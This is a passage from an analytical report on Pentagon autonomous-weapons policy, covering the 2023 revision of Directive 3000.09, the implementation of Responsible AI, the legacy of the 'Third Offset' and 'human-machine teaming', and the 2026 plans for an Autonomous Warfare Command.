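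The commission also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. It argued that countries had not agreed on a definition, that nobody could verify compliance without inspecting a weapon's code, and that Russia and China would probably not keep their promises. The commission's stance supported the American government's existing position.

### Why the Pentagon reissued the directive

Horowitz attributed the revision to Pentagon rules that require officials to reissue, update or cancel a directive within ten years. He told reporters that the release was "driven by the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" and described the changes as relatively minor clarifications and refinements. The official announcement, the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, also mentioned changes in the department and the world over the previous decade.

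The deadline explains why a new version appeared around the end of 2022, but not its contents. Scharre connects many of the additions to specific events since 2012, including the rise of deep learning, the adoption of the ethics principles, the creation of the CDAO and the division of the Pentagon's acquisition office into two. These events account for much of the new text, so Work's influence is not needed to explain that part.

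Kathleen Hicks signed the directive as deputy secretary. In the announcement, she referred to "dramatic advances in technology" and the need to lead on safety as well as on new systems. She may well have known Work's thinking from the Third Offset years, but that would not show that his seven principles shaped the directive.

### Objections to the 2023 text

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic assessed the new directive and found it inadequate. The directive does not prohibit any autonomous weapon, including those that target people, and the deputy secretary can still waive the directive's review. It applies only to the Defense Department, so it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. The two groups also objected to the deletion of several references to "control", a word that many governments prefer to "judgment"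 because it includes the physical ability to stop a weapon.

A Pentagon official told campaigners that the department had removed "control" from one passage for technical accuracy, because people kept asking how it differed from judgment. The official also rejected the complaint that a revised definition of "unintended engagement" would leave out some accidental damage, saying the revision was meant to broaden the term.

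Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, defended the revision as a clarification. She argued that the policy had never banned or authorized any particular weapon. It identified which weapons needed extra scrutiny, but some Pentagon leaders had misread it as a barrier to developing autonomous systems at all. In her view, a clearer process would correct that mistake and also cover older weapons that gain autonomous functions through an upgrade.

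Kahn convincingly explains what the directive is for but does not answer the demand for a ban, which concerns what the policy should be. Clarifying the review process also does not show the public whether anyone uses it. In 2023 an official declined to tell campaigners whether any weapon had gone through the review.

Work and Human Rights Watch agreed that the standard of "appropriate" judgment was too vague. Human Rights Watch wanted meaningful human control and a ban on weapons that operate without it, while Work wanted to confirm that a commander's initial decision was enough.

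### Both policies in late 2026

The ethics principles remain official policy, but the Pentagon has been slow to carry them out. Of the 64 lines of effort in its 2022 plan, 29 were still incomplete in April 2026. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorized posts as of February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), a report on the GAO's October audit. The Responsible AI Working Council, where officials were supposed to resolve problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials told the auditors that other work had taken priority, including guidance on generative AI.

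The auditors recommended that the CDAO address the staff shortage and define the council's responsibilities and how often it meets. They also described how the department's January 2026 AI strategy changed what "responsible" means. The strategy emphasized speed and directed that responsible AI use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. GAO still describes responsible AI as the department's way of implementing the five principles, so the strategy changed the emphasis but did not repeal the principles.

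The 2023 weapons directive also appears to be still in force. Deveraux, writing for the Army War College in January 2026, treated it as current policy and made much the same complaint that Work had made five years earlier. The directive explained how to develop autonomous weapons but gave commanders little guidance on using them, and the word "appropriate" appeared in it nearly two dozen times. He quoted Work's definition of appropriate judgment and urged the Pentagon to adopt a similar threshold. He also proposed formal procedures for investigating unintended attacks. The monograph is not official policy, but it is good evidence that the Pentagon had still not adopted Work's most distinctive proposals.

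The definitions, including what counts as autonomous, also remain in dispute. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July for updating them as the Pentagon pushed to put AI into more weapons. Under the ten-year rule, officials do not have to reissue or cancel the directive until January 2033.

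## Later usage: "offset" and "human-machine teaming" since 2017

The name "Third Offset" began to fade soon after Work left the Pentagon in July 2017. At a wargaming workshop that October, someone asked Gen. Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether the effort still existed. Selva, who had co-chaired Work's panel, the ACDP, said it did, but that Mattis had told him it was not a strategy. Mattis saw it as a method for finding new capabilities, which would then let the Pentagon build new strategies. According to Gentile and colleagues, Mattis thought the Third Offset was largely about getting information promptly to whoever needed it, and he promoted that idea but stopped using the name.

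### The 2018 National Defense Strategy

In the 2018 National Defense Strategy, which set the military's priorities, Defense Secretary Mattis wrote that competition between states, "not terrorism", was now the main concern of American national security. He warned that the country's military advantage had been eroding and called China a strategic competitor. He also counted AI and autonomy among the most important technologies and acknowledged that private companies were driving much of the innovation. Work had made all of these arguments as deputy secretary.

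Work regards the strategy as essentially the Third Offset. Elbridge Colby, who helped write it as deputy assistant secretary for strategy and force development, came close to agreeing. He told Gentile and colleagues that it showed "total evolutionary continuity with Work's endeavors" and that the Pentagon could not have produced it without the Third Offset, though he considered the strategy broader and less focused on technology. Colby's role in writing the strategy gives his opinion more weight than Work's.

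Grant, the former director of the ACDP, told Manea that much of the strategy's content came from conversations between Work and Mattis about the challenges it should address, which might explain how the ideas reached it. This is possible, since the two men overlapped for about six months in 2017. But Grant was recalling the conversations eight years later, and his memory is weaker evidence than notes from the time would be.

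In their summary, Gentile and colleagues call the strategy "the proof" of the Third Offset's influence, but in their conclusion they write that nobody can show a direct link. The conclusion is sounder, because by 2014 several other leaders were moving in a similar direction, including Carter, Selva's predecessor James Winnefeld, and Stephanie O'Sullivan, the second-ranking official in national intelligence. The Trump administration was also arguably readier than Obama's to treat China as a competitor, and Gentile and colleagues accept that it might well have done so without Work.

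Colby's most specific claim is that the strategy built on Third Offset analyses of how rivals could stop American forces from reaching a war. Work's influence on the strategy is most plausible here. Selva worried that even this influence might not last, because the ideas were in the strategy but not embedded more widely in the department, so the next secretary could discard or forget them.

### "Offset" after the Third Offset

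The word "offset" has lasted longer at the Special Competitive Studies Project, the policy group that Work advises. In 2022 the group proposed a strategy called Offset-X, under which the American military would disperse its forces and connect them through networks, lead in human-machine teaming, gain an advantage in software, and make its systems harder to disable.

Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues (2025) updated the proposal that September in *Offset-X Evolved*. They begin with a fictional American defeat over Taiwan in 2027, then urge the United States to adopt an "Offset Strategy" rather than seek superiority over every adversary, which they think would cost too much for too long. They also reject restraint, because they believe today's threats are connected and cross borders too easily. Their proposed way of fighting relies on sensors, AI and autonomy.

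Work sits on the group's board of advisors, and Ylli Bajraktari, one of his aides during the Third Offset, is the group's president. Its chair, Eric Schmidt, also chaired the NSCAI. Given these ties, the name "Offset-X" is almost certainly a deliberate reference to the Third Offset. But the group's staff wrote the 2025 paper, and they state that it does not represent a consensus of all the experts who assisted. Work's place on the board does not show that he chose the name or agreed with every recommendation.

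The paper also changes what to expect from an offset. Schmidt and Bajraktari write in their opening letter that many innovations no longer bring lasting advantages and need constant updating. On this view, the side that adapts fastest wins. In the Cold War examples, by contrast, the United States expected to benefit from a few difficult technologies for decades.

The Pentagon's recent documents tend to use other terms. The January 2026 AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, opens with a heading about "Military AI Dominance". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth does not use "offset" in the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a seven-page June memo that reorganized the military's drone programs. He calls drones essential to "maintaining decisive military advantage",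 which is close to the aim of an offset, but military leaders wanted such an advantage long before Work began writing about it.

### Is an offset a strategy or a slogan?

The numbered "offset" labels came after the first two episodes, so one objection to the word is that its history is partly a later construction. The idea itself is older. As defense secretary in 1981, Harold Brown told Congress that technology could help "offset numerical advantages of an adversary". Work and his colleagues recast this reasoning as a series of offsets, with a third one due.

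The series of offsets makes the past look more successful than it was. In the 1950s, while the United States relied on nuclear weapons to offset Soviet numbers, the Army reorganized its combat divisions to fight on a nuclear battlefield. Critics within the Army complained that the new doctrine depended too much on technology the Army had not yet fielded, and that commanders had too many units to control. By the early 1960s the Army had returned to a more conventional structure. This is an awkward precedent for the Third Offset, which also called for the services to reorganize around unproven technology.

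O'Sullivan, who supported Work's effort, called the story of the earlier offsets a "myth" but thought it was useful because it gave people permission to think differently. She was defending its value in motivating the Pentagon, not its accuracy.

Gentile and colleagues compare the enthusiasm for AI and autonomous vehicles to earlier Pentagon buzzwords such as "Revolution in Military Affairs" and "Transformation", which reflected great confidence in the 1990s and early 2000s about what new technology would do for the American military. They write that the Third Offset would be difficult to call a success if judged as a search for a decisive technology, because it did not produce a set of capabilities that offset China's and Russia's while it lasted. They judge it much more favorably as a broader effort to change how the Pentagon thought about rivals and worked with industry.

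Grant replies that critics have misunderstood the purpose of the Third Offset, which was "a competitive strategy, not a military strategy". A military strategy explains how to fight and win a war, while Work wanted to organize the department for a long contest with China over military technology. Grant recalls that Work was wary of giving the effort a "brand" but settled on "offset" because it evoked the last time the department had rallied against a specific adversary.

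Grant and Mattis both denied that the Third Offset was a military strategy, though Grant was defending it and Mattis's remark reduced its standing. Grant has a good answer to the complaint that Work never produced a war plan. He is less convincing against the comparison with earlier slogans, because a department can compete more energetically without gaining an advantage, and there is no clear way to tell from his definition whether the effort worked.

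He also rejects the charge that the Third Offset was too focused on technology, asking what other advantage an outnumbered American force would have near China's coast. This is a strong argument for seeking some technological edge, but it does not show that AI and autonomy will provide one.

### "Human-machine teaming" before and after Work

Before Work became deputy secretary, the Army was already using the term "manned-unmanned teaming" for pairing crewed helicopters with drones, which he later cited as an example. He applied the idea to the whole military and distinguished it from human-machine collaboration.

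He was still using this distinction in December 2020, in CNAS's *A Joint Warfighting Concept for Systems Warfare* (2020), his proposal for how the services should fight together in about 2040. He connected each term to a type of autonomy:

- **Autonomy at rest** is software for tasks such as planning, intelligence support and predicting when equipment needs repair. It produces human-machine collaboration.
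- **Autonomy in motion** is found in robots and vehicles. It produces human-machine combat teaming, in which people and crewed vehicles operate with uncrewed ones. It also produces machine-machine combat teaming, such as swarms of cheap weapons that coordinate their attacks.

To support the case for collaboration, Work cited the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who had concluded that weak players with computers and a good process could beat both strong computers alone and strong players with computers and a worse process. Chess is an imperfect guide to war, since both players can see the whole board and neither can jam the other's computer. Still, Work wrote that the first nation to master collaboration and teaming would have "a multi-decade advantage in battle", although in 2015 he had declined to promise a lead of that kind.

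The closest match among later programs is the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, which is almost exactly what Work meant by human-machine combat teaming. Grant, a former aide, sees "echoes" of the Third Offset in the program. He recalls that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was experimenting early on with drones that would extend a formation's range and absorb enemy fire. Work had also long been interested in such aircraft, and in 2007 and 2008 he and Thomas Ehrhard published two papers on uncrewed combat aircraft for the Navy's carriers. But the evidence supports only a resemblance, because Grant was comparing them from memory and cited no program document, and by his account, DARPA has at least as good a claim to the idea.

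The Army's human-machine integrated formations combine soldiers with robots so that machines can take some of the most dangerous jobs. Work held a similar view. Grant remembers him saying that if the first one through the door is a soldier, "we're stupid", because it should be a robot. The case for his influence here rests on similar ideas and partly similar wording, with no document to connect them. The Army's term is "integrated", not "teaming", and Modern War Journal (2026), published at West Point, likewise used "human-machine integration" in March. Grant also thinks the Army has been especially slow to embrace autonomy, so his account does little to support the claim that it followed Work's lead.

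The Special Competitive Studies Project has moved away from the term "human-machine teaming" but has not abandoned it. In their 2025 letter, Schmidt and Bajraktari list human-machine teaming as one of the four recommendations from 2022, then call it "autonomy" in the next paragraph. They describe a shift "from a war with machines to a war of machines". Lyons and colleagues still use the older phrase when they summarize the 2022 proposal.

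### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under a four-star officer. Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reported that it would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers normally held by the Army, Navy or Air Force. Hegseth wants to establish the command by 1 October 2027, and a team called Project Agincourt is to prepare for it. He put the new drone office from his June memo in charge of the project, according to *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), a news summary of the Pentagon's announcement.

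The official language so far is about autonomy. In the June memo Hegseth writes of "unmanned and autonomous systems" and never of human-machine teaming. On 30 November the leaders of Project Agincourt issued a one-page memo, which Vincent quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). They describe the command's mission as leading the department in "autonomous warfare" with "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". They do not mention teaming in the mission statement either.

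The Pentagon still plans to use people in combat. Hegseth also announced new military specialties for "autonomous warfighters", and wants operators to work closely with engineers so that they can adapt equipment quickly. But he and his officials talk mainly about acquiring large numbers of machines at low cost, whereas Work usually described autonomy as a way to make skilled people more effective.

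Their approach to cost is close to Work's. According to Grant, Work considered hypersonic missiles too expensive to buy in large numbers and pressed for cheap autonomous systems instead. The new command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more to defeat a weapon than the weapon costs. The head of the June drone office also has powers similar to the Rickover-style ones Work once wanted for the JAIC, and can set technical and safety standards, direct how the services budget for drones, and stop a system from entering service. That is more authority than the JAIC ever had, but the office does not control most existing major programs or decide how commanders use drones in operations.

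None of this traces the command back to Work. The references in the June memo are four executive orders from 2025 and Hegseth's own drone memo of that July, and Hegseth presented the command as a response to the war in Ukraine. A more recent precedent came a year before the announcement, when Lyons and colleagues recommended a Joint Warfare and Innovation Command that would combine new ways of fighting with the purchase of new technology. Their command would have covered much more than drones, and the similarity alone does not show that Hegseth's officials used their paper.

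Hegseth comes closest to the old vocabulary in his choice of the name Agincourt. He recalled how an outnumbered English army defeated the French with the longbow in 1415, and compared it to cheap drones defeating expensive weapons. He was describing an offset without calling it one, and his story has the same weakness as the Cold War versions, since France, as Vincent noted, went on to win the war.

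The project's leaders gave themselves until 4 December to direct the services on robotics career fields and until 31 December to consult Congress about the command's powers. They plan to send President Trump their choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The career rules may be a better test of Work's idea than the mission statement, because they will have to specify what people do alongside machines.
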